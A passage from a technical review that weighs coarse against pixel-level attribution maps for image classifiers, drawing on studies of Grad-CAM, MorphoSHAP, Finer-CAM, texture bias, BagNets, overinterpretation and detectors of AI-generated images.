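The large gain for ResNet50 on CelebA is better evidence than the correlation, because changing the weight of those regions changed the decisions, while shuffled regions had almost no effect on average. The difference between the datasets also fits the rule about cells. The regions that pointed to the task (the hair) and to the shortcut (mainly the lower face) didn't overlap on CelebA, but the corresponding regions largely overlapped on CheXpert, so changing their weights there could help little. Achara and colleagues also suggest other reasons, including that the fluid's location varies between X-rays.

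Achara and colleagues argue that regions work better than pixels because pixel scores are sensitive to noise and to chance differences between training runs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of feature-attribution methods, likewise warns that high-frequency artefacts often dominate pixel-level maps, and that readable maps usually require smoothing or grouping into regions. As evidence, Achara and colleagues report that their correlations hardly change between training runs. This shows that regions are stable enough, but it doesn't compare them with pixels.

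The OSCAR paper recommends reporting results for both coarse and fine partitions, and for anatomical regions where an atlas exists. Coarse grids suit diffuse cues, while fine ones may capture local cues but with more noise. The paper's own results are little help in choosing between them, however. ResNet50's last layer has only 7×7 = 49 cells for images of this size, and every partition of the photographs and X-rays had at least 64 regions. The finer partitions therefore divided an enlarged map that contained no further detail, which may be why the correlations barely differ between partitions. OSCAR also needs aligned images, so that a region means the same thing in each, and any faults in the maps carry over into its results.

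Supporters of pixel-level maps can answer that researchers should address noise rather than give up detail. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that attribution maps are highly unstable under tiny changes to the image, and offers a way to guarantee that each pixel's importance score is stable, although a stable score can still be wrong.

### Selecting causes

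The second argument for coarse maps is based on how people explain events. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He concludes that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and instead pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) adds that the relevant causes depend on the recipient's interests as well as on statistical weight. A pixel-level map with 50,176 scores leaves all of this selection to the viewer, while a Grad-CAM map has only 49 scores, of which perhaps five are high.

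Some technical evidence supports using units larger than single pixels. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, look for a set of features that preserves the classifier's prediction whatever the rest of the image contains. Across five explanation methods and six datasets, measures based on superpixels were more effective at this than measures based on single pixels.

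People may also read fine maps as if they were coarse. *Cluster Paths* (2025) applies four attribution methods to four CelebA photographs, two of which the network had classified correctly. It describes the results by region, reporting that the scores fell mostly on hair in the correct cases and on eyes, noses and mouths in the others. However, four photographs are too few to establish a pattern.

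The argument is weak because enlarging the units does not in itself select causes. A single cell over the goldfinch's head combines the beak, the eye and the feathers without distinguishing between them. A fine map can also be selective, since keeping the top 1% of its pixels leaves about 500, which might trace only the beak. *Explainable AI* (2017), which Miller co-wrote, even allows that a picture may be a powerful way to show many causes at once.

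Miller also finds that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. A blob on the bird may be enough to answer "why goldfinch and not cat?", but answering "why goldfinch and not siskin?", a similar finch, requires identifying a difference in beak or plumage. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) notes that current attribution maps have difficulty with decisions between classes with similar features. A coarse comparison of the two classes, as in Finer-CAM, could help if the distinguishing marks lie in different cells. Miller's findings support short explanations that fit the question, and these may be coarse or fine.

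### Deep layers and cost

The third argument is that only the later layers of a network record patterns that belong to one class. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to successively earlier layers of VGG-16, the maps located a tiger cat less and less well. On this view, the information about the class is in the coarse grid of those later layers. Grad-CAM is also typically about ten times faster than covering patches of the image one at a time.

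The argument that coarse maps take less computation is the easiest to answer. LRP and gradient times input produce pixel-level maps with only one forward and one backward pass each. Disentangled Masked Backpropagation takes more computation, but so does LIME, whose maps are coarse.

The class-specific patterns in deep layers are built from edges and textures in the layers below. FG-CAM starts from the last layer and still produces fine maps, so a map that starts from a deep layer need not be coarse.

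The rule about cells also runs into difficulty in deeper layers, because more of the photograph affects each cell. The extreme case is the standard vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and lets information pass between all of them. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that the evidence such a network credits to one region depends on the whole image. A high score in the bottom left corner could partly reflect the horse in the middle, even though the horse and the watermark lie in different cells. Lapuschkin and colleagues guarded against this error by editing out the watermark and running the classifier again, and anyone with a coarse map can make the same check.

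## The argument that neither kind of map is an adequate explanation

Some critics think that every attribution map, whatever its resolution, shows where the evidence lies but not what it is or how the network used it, which takes further work to find out. Lapuschkin and colleagues, for example, used a map to trace the evidence to a corner of the horse photographs, but they had to edit the pictures to show that the copyright tag there produced the label.

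### Where, but not what or how

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes this argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She says that a map can help find the parts of an image that a classifier ignores, but doesn't show how the classifier uses the rest. In her example, the maps for two different classes look essentially the same, so neither explains why the network chose one class over the other. She prefers models that people can understand directly to explanations of opaque ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) makes the same point about pixels and adds that different methods often produce different maps, so it is unclear which, if any, matches the network.

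*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* compares a bird that a network correctly labels "Laysan albatross" with one that it mistakes for a frigatebird. Both maps highlight the bird.

A sharper map would sometimes show the difference, as a supporter of pixel-level maps could argue, but not always. For example, two classifiers might look at only two pixels, each black (0) or white (1). Classifier A adds the two values, while Classifier B multiplies them and doubles the result.

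| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Output, both pixels white | 2 | 2 |
| Output, only one pixel white | 1 | 0 |
| Output, both pixels black | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each white pixel | 1 | 1 |

When both pixels are white, the two maps are identical, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same scores. Each map has the highest possible resolution, and its scores add up exactly to the output. Yet A counts each pixel separately, while B responds only to the two together. If the pixels stood for a beak and a wing band, hiding the wing band would halve A's score for "goldfinch" and reduce B's to zero. A map with one number per location cannot show this difference, however small the locations are.

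In medicine, it is easy to mistake a highlighted location for a diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a review that covers the reading of children's electrocardiograms, warns that a highlighted stretch of the trace doesn't prove that an algorithm's output is based on established heart physiology. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma* says explanations are most useful when they match features that endoscopists already know, such as brownish areas or changes in the smallest blood vessels. It recommends checking explanations against experts' outlines of the lesion. But that check measures plausibility, and a network that relied on a reflection inside the lesion could pass it.

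The critics agree that both kinds of map leave something out, but they disagree about what an explanation should add. Some want it to identify the cue the classifier used. Others want it to compare classes, to show enough of the image for the classifier to assign the same label, or to serve a stated purpose.

### Naming the cue

Concept-based methods are meant to name the cue using activity inside the network. A typical method cuts many photographs of one class into patches and records how strongly each patch activates the network's units. It then searches for a few activation patterns that, added together in varying amounts, approximately reproduce all the recordings. Each pattern is a candidate concept. A person looks at the patches where it is strongest and gives it a name, such as "yellow wing band". To measure the pattern's importance, the method removes it from the activations and records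 how far the class score falls.

Suppose a patch activates three units at 3, 1 and 3. This is three times the pattern (1, 0, 1) plus one times the pattern (0, 1, 0). If the class score weights the units by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 2.6. Removing the first pattern leaves 0.2, so nearly all of the score depended on that pattern. But the arithmetic doesn't show that "yellow wing band" is the right name for it.

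*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) instead takes the names from the geometry of the picture. The method thresholds the photograph at different grey levels. At each level, it fills any holes in the connected bright or dark areas and uses the results as candidate shapes. Any two shapes are either separate or nested. The method discards a candidate if more than half of it overlaps with shapes already kept. KernelSHAP then estimates a Shapley value for each remaining shape by covering different combinations of shapes with grey.

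Each shape also gets a size from 1 to 8 and one of six names: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. Under simple naming rules, a shape is elongated if the tightest rectangle around it is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide. A wing band 60 pixels long and 20 pixels wide is therefore elongated. It covers 1,200 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 photograph, or 2.4%, so it is size 2 (1% to 5%). If its Shapley value is 0.41, the explanation is "size 2, elongated, +0.41". Unlike individual pixels, these labels mean the same thing in every photograph, so researchers can add them up over a whole class.

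Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including ImageNet and EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures. The scores below are averages over three networks.

| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | EuroSAT deletion | EuroSAT insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.253 | 0.685 | 0.453 | 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.144 | 0.435 | 0.197 | 0.277 |
| KernelSHAP with superpixels | 0.223 | 0.736 | 0.364 | 0.616 |
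| PartitionSHAP (nested rectangles) | 0.280 | 0.847 | 0.384 | 0.683 |
| MorphoSHAP | 0.126 | 0.876 | 0.116 | 0.885 |

MorphoSHAP had the best insertion score on four of the five datasets and the best deletion score on three, but the methods were not all tested in the same way. The researchers inserted and deleted whole shapes for MorphoSHAP, but used pixels or the methods' own regions for the others. A single shape can cover more than half of a photograph, so one step may restore most of the object. In a separate test on 200 pictures from ImageNet and EuroSAT, the default settings gave a deletion score of 0.244, about twice the values in the table.

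The names are less reliable than these scores suggest. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to 493 pictures of traffic signs, whose shapes are standardised by law. It found and correctly named the sign's shape in 74% of the pictures when it used a learned program for naming, and in 57% when it used fixed rules. The summaries for whole classes are also inconsistent. For street signs, the appendix text lists the share of rectangles as 46.2%, but the accompanying table lists it as 10.0%. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when a prediction relies mainly on fine texture, which is one of the cues that led Ruiz and colleagues to demand pixel-level maps.

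The researchers also ran a study with 43 people. In one task, participants saw a heatmap next to a photograph with only the most important area visible, and chose the object from four options or answered "not sure". The visible area was the same size for every method. Participants were right in 91.7% of cases with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT (which divides the picture into nested regions) and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. They answered fastest with MorphoSHAP, but the time differences were not statistically significant. In another task, they saw the whole photograph, its correct label and all four heatmaps, and picked the one or two that best explained the label. MorphoSHAP won 60.1% of the time, ShapBPT 24.6% and Grad-CAM 15.2%.

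The participants preferred MorphoSHAP, although they had guessed slightly better with Grad-CAM's coarse maps. Both tasks used heatmaps without the names of the shapes, so the study can't show whether naming a cue helps.

Requiring a name doesn't favour any fixed resolution. MorphoSHAP's shapes range from less than 1% of the picture to more than half of it, and the right size is the size of the cue. Small shapes did seem to matter. In the test on 200 pictures, the insertion score was 0.737 with four equal size bands and 0.898 with eight logarithmically spaced bands, which separate the small sizes more finely. But changing the bands also changes the units that the test inserts, so part of the gain may come from the measurement.

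### Why this class and not a similar one

An explanation can correctly identify a cue and still not answer the question being asked. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that fur texture may explain why a network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat". They sort the questions a map might answer by reference frame, meaning whether the question involves a comparison, and by how broad the class is.

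| | A single class | A group of classes |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Comparison | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why dog and not cat? |

Elisha and colleagues use "granularity" to mean the breadth of the class, which is independent of the map's resolution. Both coarse and pixel-level maps can answer questions about narrow classes or broad groups.

Standard tests don't measure whether a map explains why a classifier chose one class over another. Suppose one map of a goldfinch marks the wing band and another marks the beak. The beak looks much the same on a siskin, so the second map does little to explain why the classifier chose goldfinch over siskin.

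| | "Goldfinch" | "Siskin" | Siskin minus goldfinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Wing band removed | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Beak removed | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

A deletion test would rate the maps equally, because the probability of "goldfinch" falls to 0.3 either way. Elisha and colleagues propose a score based on the last column instead. They remove the top 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and compute the area under the curve of the difference. The map of the wing band does better because removing the band changes the classifier's prediction from goldfinch to siskin.

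On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a version of Grad-CAM adapted to comparisons scored 22.6, while Integrated Gradients scored 13.5. The coarse method did better than the pixel-level one on the narrower question, at least on this test. Blacking out a compact region may also destroy more of an object than blacking out the same number of scattered pixels, which would favour coarse maps. The highest score, 25.1, went to Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed. The researchers also conclude from the higher scores for groups that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the two kinds of score measure different quantities.

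*Finer-CAM* needs only a small change to Grad-CAM to produce a contrastive map. Grad-CAM gives feature map k a weight αₖ(c) for class c. Finer-CAM subtracts a fraction γ of the weight for a similar class d:

αₖ(c, d) = αₖ(c) − γ × αₖ(d)

The default value of γ is 0.6. With invented weights for the two finches, the result is:

| Feature map | Weight for "goldfinch" | Weight for "siskin" | Finer-CAM weight |
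|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Wing band | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.34 |

Grad-CAM would score the beak above an equally strong wing band, while Finer-CAM would score the wing band higher. Finer-CAM's subtraction has to happen before the ReLU. Subtracting one finished map from another gives noisy results because the ReLU has already set the negative totals to zero.

The blue grosbeak and the grandala both have blue bodies and differ mainly in the colour of their wings. In a published example, Grad-CAM highlights the body and Finer-CAM highlights the wings. In another example, the highlighted part of an Andean siskin moved from the wing to the head to the back as the comparison species changed. No single map, at any resolution, could have shown which part mattered in each of the three comparisons.

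The measured gains are modest. The Finer-CAM paper measures the relative drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the similar class's. In the goldfinch example, this is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 for the wing band and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the beak. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, removing the top 5% of pixels gave a relative drop of 0.101 with Grad-CAM and 0.112 with Finer-CAM, and the deletion score was 0.024 for both. Some improvement is expected, because the method targets the same difference that the test measures. On another bird dataset, comparing the target with the runner-up class raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.198, but comparing it with the fourth-place class didn't raise it.

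*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* presents a method that replaces features of a misclassified photograph to explain the error. The method finds the cell of the last feature grid that contributes most to the wrong label, replaces its contents with similar contents from a correctly classified photograph, and repeats this until the label becomes correct. Comparing the features before and after shows which regions supported the wrong label and which ones the right label depends on. These regions are again cells of a coarse grid.

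Contrasting similar classes narrows down the location, but the viewer still has to infer which feature the network used there. When Finer-CAM marks the grosbeak's wing, a viewer concludes that the network used the wing's colour because the viewer already knows how the two species differ. The map might have looked the same if the network had used the shape of the feathers.

### Enough to keep the label

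A more formal standard requires the highlighted part to be sufficient, which means that the classifier would give the same label if it saw only that part. Write h for the classifier's vector of class scores, x for the photograph, S for the set of pixels kept, and b for a fixed filling, such as grey, for all the others. S is sufficient relative to b if

arg max h(x on S, b elsewhere) = arg max h(x)

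where arg max picks the class with the highest score. A stricter definition requires the equation to hold for every possible filling.

Whether a set of pixels is sufficient can depend on how the other pixels are filled, as the four-pixel classifier with weights of 2, −1, 4 and 5 shows. Its pixels had brightnesses of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0. Suppose it answers "goldfinch" whenever the total exceeds 1.5. Pixel 3 contributes 2.0, so it is sufficient if the other pixels are black. But if pixel 2 is white, the total falls to 1.0 and the label changes. Keeping pixel 1 as well prevents this, because pixels 1 and 3 together contribute 3.8 and the total can't fall below 2.8 however the others are filled. Keeping pixel 2 instead also works, even though it counts against the label. Pixels 2 and 3 together contribute 1.8, and the other two pixels can't lower the total because their weights are positive.

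Sufficiency can also help show how a classifier combines its evidence. If the two classifiers from the first example label an image "goldfinch" whenever their output exceeds 0.5, either white pixel alone is enough for A, while B needs both, a difference the attribution maps could not show.

Alkhatib and Lowry aim for regions that keep the prediction whatever the excluded pixels contain, but their calculations fill those pixels in only one way. Their method starts from an existing attribution map. For each photograph in a calibration set, it finds the highest threshold at which the pixels scoring at or above it keep the label. It then picks a single threshold no higher than those found for about 95% of these photographs, or whatever level the user chooses. In a new photograph, it keeps every pixel that scores at or above this threshold. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past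 cases to bound the error rate on new ones. The guarantee assumes that the new photographs come from the same source as the calibration set.

They compared this pixel rule with a superpixel rule, which keeps a whole superpixel if it contains enough high-scoring pixels. The figures are for a 95% confidence level and maps from FastSHAP, a program trained to estimate Shapley values quickly.

| Dataset | Area kept, pixel rule | Labels preserved, pixel rule | Area kept, superpixel rule | Labels preserved, superpixel rule |
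|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals-10 | 30.2% | 86.9% | 24.4% | 93.0% |
| Dogs and Cats | 18.9% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 94.9% |
| Imagenette | 37.4% | 84.8% | 36.7% | 96.0% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 82.3% | 87.6% | 56.6% | 90.5% |
| Flowers 102 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.7% |

The pixel rule fell well short of 95% on four of the five datasets. One possible reason is that the proof assumes that any threshold below a successful one also succeeds. Lowering the threshold adds pixels, and in a real network the added pixels can change the label.

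On Dogs and Cats, the pixel rule kept about half as much of the picture as the superpixel rule but preserved fewer labels. At similar success rates, which allow a fairer comparison, compact regions preserved labels with less of the image than scattered pixels did. With its confidence level raised to 99%, the pixel rule preserved 95.6% of the labels and kept 46.7% of the area, compared with 36.1% for the superpixel rule in the table. On Imagenette, it needed 80.2% of the area to preserve 96.4% of the labels.

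This result supports displaying regions, but not using coarse attribution maps, because the superpixel rule uses pixel scores to decide which regions to keep. A sufficient region can also be useless as an explanation. For the 102 kinds of flower, for example, the sufficient region was nearly the whole photograph. A few scattered pixels may also be enough for a network to classify an image without meaning anything to a person.

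### What the explanation is for

A watermark can influence a label without being enough to produce it alone, so sufficiency is an odd requirement for someone who wants to know whether the watermark mattered. This suggests judging an explanation by its purpose. Elisha and colleagues cite Doshi-Velez and Kim, who called in 2017 for a rigorous science of interpretability based on clearly stated aims. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) sorts explanations by what people want from them. Some expose a model's inner mechanisms, some make an output understandable, and others support stable generalisations about the model. Each kind has its own criteria, so a map can fail as an account of the mechanism and still serve another purpose well.

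Buijsman (2022) proposes a more general criterion in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (explainable AI). He borrows a definition from the philosophy of science that treats an explanation as a generalisation that shows what would happen in other cases. An explanation is deeper if its variables are more abstract, it covers a broader range of cases, or it is more accurate.

By this definition, a Grad-CAM blob on the goldfinch's head is not yet an explanation, because it doesn't give the output for a photograph with the head hidden. A gradient does predict the output, but only for very slight changes to one picture. LIME's formula for the goldfinch covers larger changes, such as greying out the whole bird. The finding that a copyright tag pushes a classifier towards "horse" is more general still. Its variable is the presence of a tag rather than the brightness of particular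 pixels, and it applies to many photographs, including one of a sports car. It is less exact than the gradient, since it doesn't give the size of the increase in the score.

By Buijsman's criterion, therefore, smaller units do not in themselves make an explanation better. Larger units often make it more abstract and broader. Detail improves an explanation when it makes the generalisation more accurate, for example when the label depends on the shape of the beak and a rule about the whole head would often be wrong.

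The demand to know how a network used its evidence can also go too far. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues that people can expect explanation methods to give causes, but not reasons. A reason shows why a decision seemed good to the decision-maker, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Opaque models don't, and users who expect reasons from them may rely on them too much. An account of which changes would switch the network's label from "goldfinch" to "siskin" could satisfy Buijsman without attributing any reasoning to the network.

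### Names need checking too

Defenders of maps can reply that a named concept or shape can be plausible but unfaithful, just like a heatmap. The phrase "elongated structure" describes the outline of an area that the method covered with grey, but the network may have responded to the colour inside the outline or to the artificial edge that the grey patch created. Similarly, a person who names a concept after looking at the patches where it is strongest might call it "yellow" when the network responded to stripes, if all the yellow patches are also striped.

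Naming a cue in a particular photograph also requires locating it. MorphoSHAP has to outline a shape before it can name or score it. The Finer-CAM paper uses location to check names. It uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to make a map for an attribute such as "red epaulets", with the features for "bird" subtracted. If this map highlights the same area as the classifier's own map, the researchers conclude that the classifier recognised the attribute. But a bird's head colour and head shape occupy the same area, so the maps could match even if the classifier recognised a different attribute.

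Changing the attribute itself is a stronger check. A researcher could recolour the wing band without altering its outline, then restore the colour and alter the outline, and see which change affects the label. Like editing out the copyright tag, this test doesn't need a map of any particular resolution, but the edit must be precise enough to leave everything else unchanged. Greying out a whole 32×32 cell to test a beak 20 pixels long would also remove the eye.

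## How small the visual cues are that classifiers use

The case for pixel-level maps rests on the assumption that classifiers use cues too small for a coarse map to separate, which in a photograph 224 pixels wide usually means smaller than a 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell. Ruiz and colleagues supported this assumption by citing evidence that networks rely more on texture than on shape. Later experiments cast doubt on whether "texture" is the right word for these cues, but still suggest that many of them are small. A small cue can also occur all over an object, in which case a sharp map that highlights only a few pixels is misleading.

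### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested the long-held assumption that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. It used pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, made by style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of "tabby cat", but its top label for the repainted one was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%.

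The full set had 1,280 pictures in 16 everyday categories. The researchers used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category.

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
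| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. The preference depended on the training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

### Removing one cue at a time

Testing a network on images whose shape and texture conflict shows which cue it follows, but not which one it needs in an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* and also find three faults in the design. The repainted pictures carried over colours and parts of the outline along with the texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to detect. People answered by clicking on silhouette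 icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

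| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was weak and almost three quarters when the pieces were small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape (the shapes of parts) and that better training reduces this reliance.

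The grids give a rough idea of how large the important shapes are. The pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the 3×3 grid and 37 in the 6×6 grid, but the shapes need not be between those sizes, because cuts also damage smaller cues. If a square cue 20 pixels wide is placed at random in the photograph, every cut misses it about 65% of the time in the 3×3 grid but only about 26% in the 6×6 grid. The finer grid also adds two and a half times as much artificial edge. The result is therefore compatible with cues that fit inside one Grad-CAM cell.

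The filter also left about half of the texture in place, by the researchers' own measures. Texture mattered more for networks trained on aerial and satellite images, which depended on it heavily, while those trained on medical images depended more on colour. The premise of the 2021 argument therefore can't rest on a general claim that networks prefer texture. It still holds in a weaker form, because a coarse map hides the shape of a beak as well as the texture of feathers.

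### Patches of 9 to 33 pixels

A more direct way to learn how small useful cues can be is to build a network that sees nothing larger. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, did this by altering ResNet-50 so that each of its final features depends on one small square patch. Their networks, called BagNets, compute the evidence for each class in every patch and average it:

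S = (1/N) × Σₚ e(p)

Here e(p) is the evidence from patch p, and N is the number of patches. The position of a patch makes no difference, so a BagNet cannot detect whether a beak is attached to a head.

Geirhos and colleagues report the accuracies below. They count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five labels out of 1,000, which random guessing would achieve 0.5% of the time.

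| What the network can combine | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9×9 pixels | 70.0% |
| 17×17 pixels | 80.3% |
| 33×33 pixels | 86.4% |
| The whole photograph (ResNet-50) | 92.9% |

A 9×9-pixel patch is less than a tenth of the area of a Grad-CAM cell. Some cues are also unexpected. BagNets often recognise the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

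BagNets show that small cues are enough to do well on ImageNet, but ordinary networks might still use larger ones. So Brendel and Bethge checked whether separate parts of a photograph contribute independently in ordinary networks. If they do, and hiding a wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2 while hiding the saddle lowers it by 1, hiding both should lower it by 3. In VGG-16, the separate effects roughly added up for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Distant parts interacted more in deeper networks, so BagNets are a less accurate model of how those networks work.

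They also used a BagNet's map to decide which parts of a photograph to hide from other networks. Hiding the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8×8 pixels, about 13% of the picture, reduced ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class to 0.263. Choosing the squares with Integrated Gradients, a pixel-level method applied to ResNet-50 itself, reduced it only to 0.492. ResNet-50 apparently depends on many of the same small parts as a BagNet, and Integrated Gradients was worse at finding them.

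### A small cue can be everywhere

A BagNet labels a photograph by averaging the evidence from all its patches, and individual patches may contribute very little. Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch's evidence with a yes or no, depending on whether the evidence passed a threshold. With a suitable threshold, accuracy stayed within three to four percentage points of the original, so the number of patches in favour of a class was nearly as informative as the strength of their evidence.

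The size of a cue is separate from how widely it is spread across the image. In a simplified, hypothetical example, two classifiers recognise a goldfinch by adding up evidence from small patches. One looks for the beak and the other for the feather pattern.

| | Beak classifier | Feather classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with evidence | 1 | 60 |
| Evidence from each | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Total evidence | 3.00 | 3.00 |
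| Evidence in the five highest patches | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| Total after hiding those five | 0.00 | 2.75 |

Both cues fit into one patch. A sharp map of only the five highest-scoring patches explains the beak classifier completely. For the feather classifier, it shows only a twelfth of the evidence, and small errors in the scores decide which five patches appear. A viewer might conclude that the network had found a special mark on the wing. A blob over the whole body would show more accurately where the evidence was, but not that the cue was the feather pattern.

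### Labels from a twentieth of the pixels

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found much stranger small cues. They say a classifier "overinterprets" a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person.

Their search, backward selection, tries masking each pixel in turn and removes the one whose masking reduces the classifier's confidence in its label the least. It repeats this until no pixels remain, and the last ones removed rank highest. In the four-pixel classifier from earlier, the pixels contributed 1.8, −0.2, 2.0 and 0 to "goldfinch". If masking means painting a pixel black, the search removes pixel 2 first, because that raises the total to 3.8. It then removes pixel 4, which changes nothing, then pixel 1, and finally pixel 3, which ranks highest.

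The photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, are only 32×32 pixels, so a full search of one image takes about half a million runs of the network. A 299×299 ImageNet photograph would need about four billion, so for ImageNet Carter and colleagues used the gradient to rank all the remaining pixels at once and removed 100 at each step.

They kept the top 5% of pixels (about 51) in each CIFAR-10 picture and the top 10% (about 8,940) in each ImageNet picture. They set the rest to zero and trained new networks on what was left. The last two columns show how accurately these networks classified test pictures reduced in the same way.

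| Dataset and network | Full pictures | Selected pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

Four people who tried to classify the reduced CIFAR-10 pictures were right 19.2% of the time, where guessing would give 10%.

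A network can be very confident about a picture unlike any it has seen, so confidence on a few scattered pixels proves little. To answer this objection, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on these pixels. If the pixels had only misled the original network, a new one should have learned nothing from them that helped with unseen pictures. But what the new networks learned did help, even when their design differed from the original's. Accuracy was between 92% and 95% in all six pairings of CIFAR-10 designs. The researchers conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns in the datasets, which a network can use without learning what the objects look like.

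That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, random pixels did almost as well as selected ones on ImageNet. With Inception v3, they did slightly better when the right label only had to be among the top five, at 85.4% against 83.7%. Much of the signal there may be the colours and layout that survive in any scattered sample. Second, the original network saw the whole photograph when it selected pixels to support its own label, so their positions could pass that label on to the new network. Training on the positions alone, with every selected pixel painted white, would help separate the two explanations.

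A coarse map might have revealed part of the problem. In the ImageNet photographs, the selected pixels clustered near the borders. For a pizza, they lay mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they lay in the sky. The border and the object occupy different cells of a coarse map, so a faithful one could have shown that the classifier relied on the background, but not that a few scattered pixels inside those cells were enough for it to classify the image.

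Even a pixel-level map might not reveal the small cues a classifier uses. Carter and colleagues found that backward selection often removed the most salient ImageNet pixels first. An attribution map describes the classifier's response to the whole photograph, whereas backward selection finds one of possibly many sets of pixels that can replace the photograph. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version of the search chose pixels near the edges of the image, while the full search with random tie-breaking chose more from the centre. A perfectly sharp picture of either set would still not show that the network had used those pixels and ignored the others.

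### Traces of image generators

Detectors of AI-generated images, for example, use cues that are tiny and spread out. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained one for photographs in online shop reviews, where people can use a forged picture to get a refund. Their paper, *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, describes the evidence of generation as a statistical pattern spread across the image rather than a compact object.

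Their data contained a shortcut of the same kind. The 169,751 real photographs were WebP files, and the 16,776 generated ones were JPEGs. Each format leaves different faint traces throughout a picture. The first detector scored 0.9999 on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect, but only 0.7254 after the researchers converted the generated test pictures to WebP. They found the shortcut by changing the format rather than by looking at a map of locations, which would have had no distinctive area to highlight.

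The researchers first tried to repair the detector by converting only the generated training pictures, but it learned to recognise that conversion. It then assigned a median probability of 0.0004 of being fake to generated pictures in their original format. Applying the same final compression to real and generated pictures alike worked much better, and the average score on files in their original formats rose from 0.680 to 0.892.

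Kuturin and colleagues then tested seventeen kinds of map on the repaired detector, using 200 real photographs with a local AI edit and 60 fully generated pictures. They blurred regions in the order each map ranked them, measured the average fall in the detector's score, and subtracted the fall for a random map.

| Map | Edited photographs | Fully generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | +0.177 | +0.106 |
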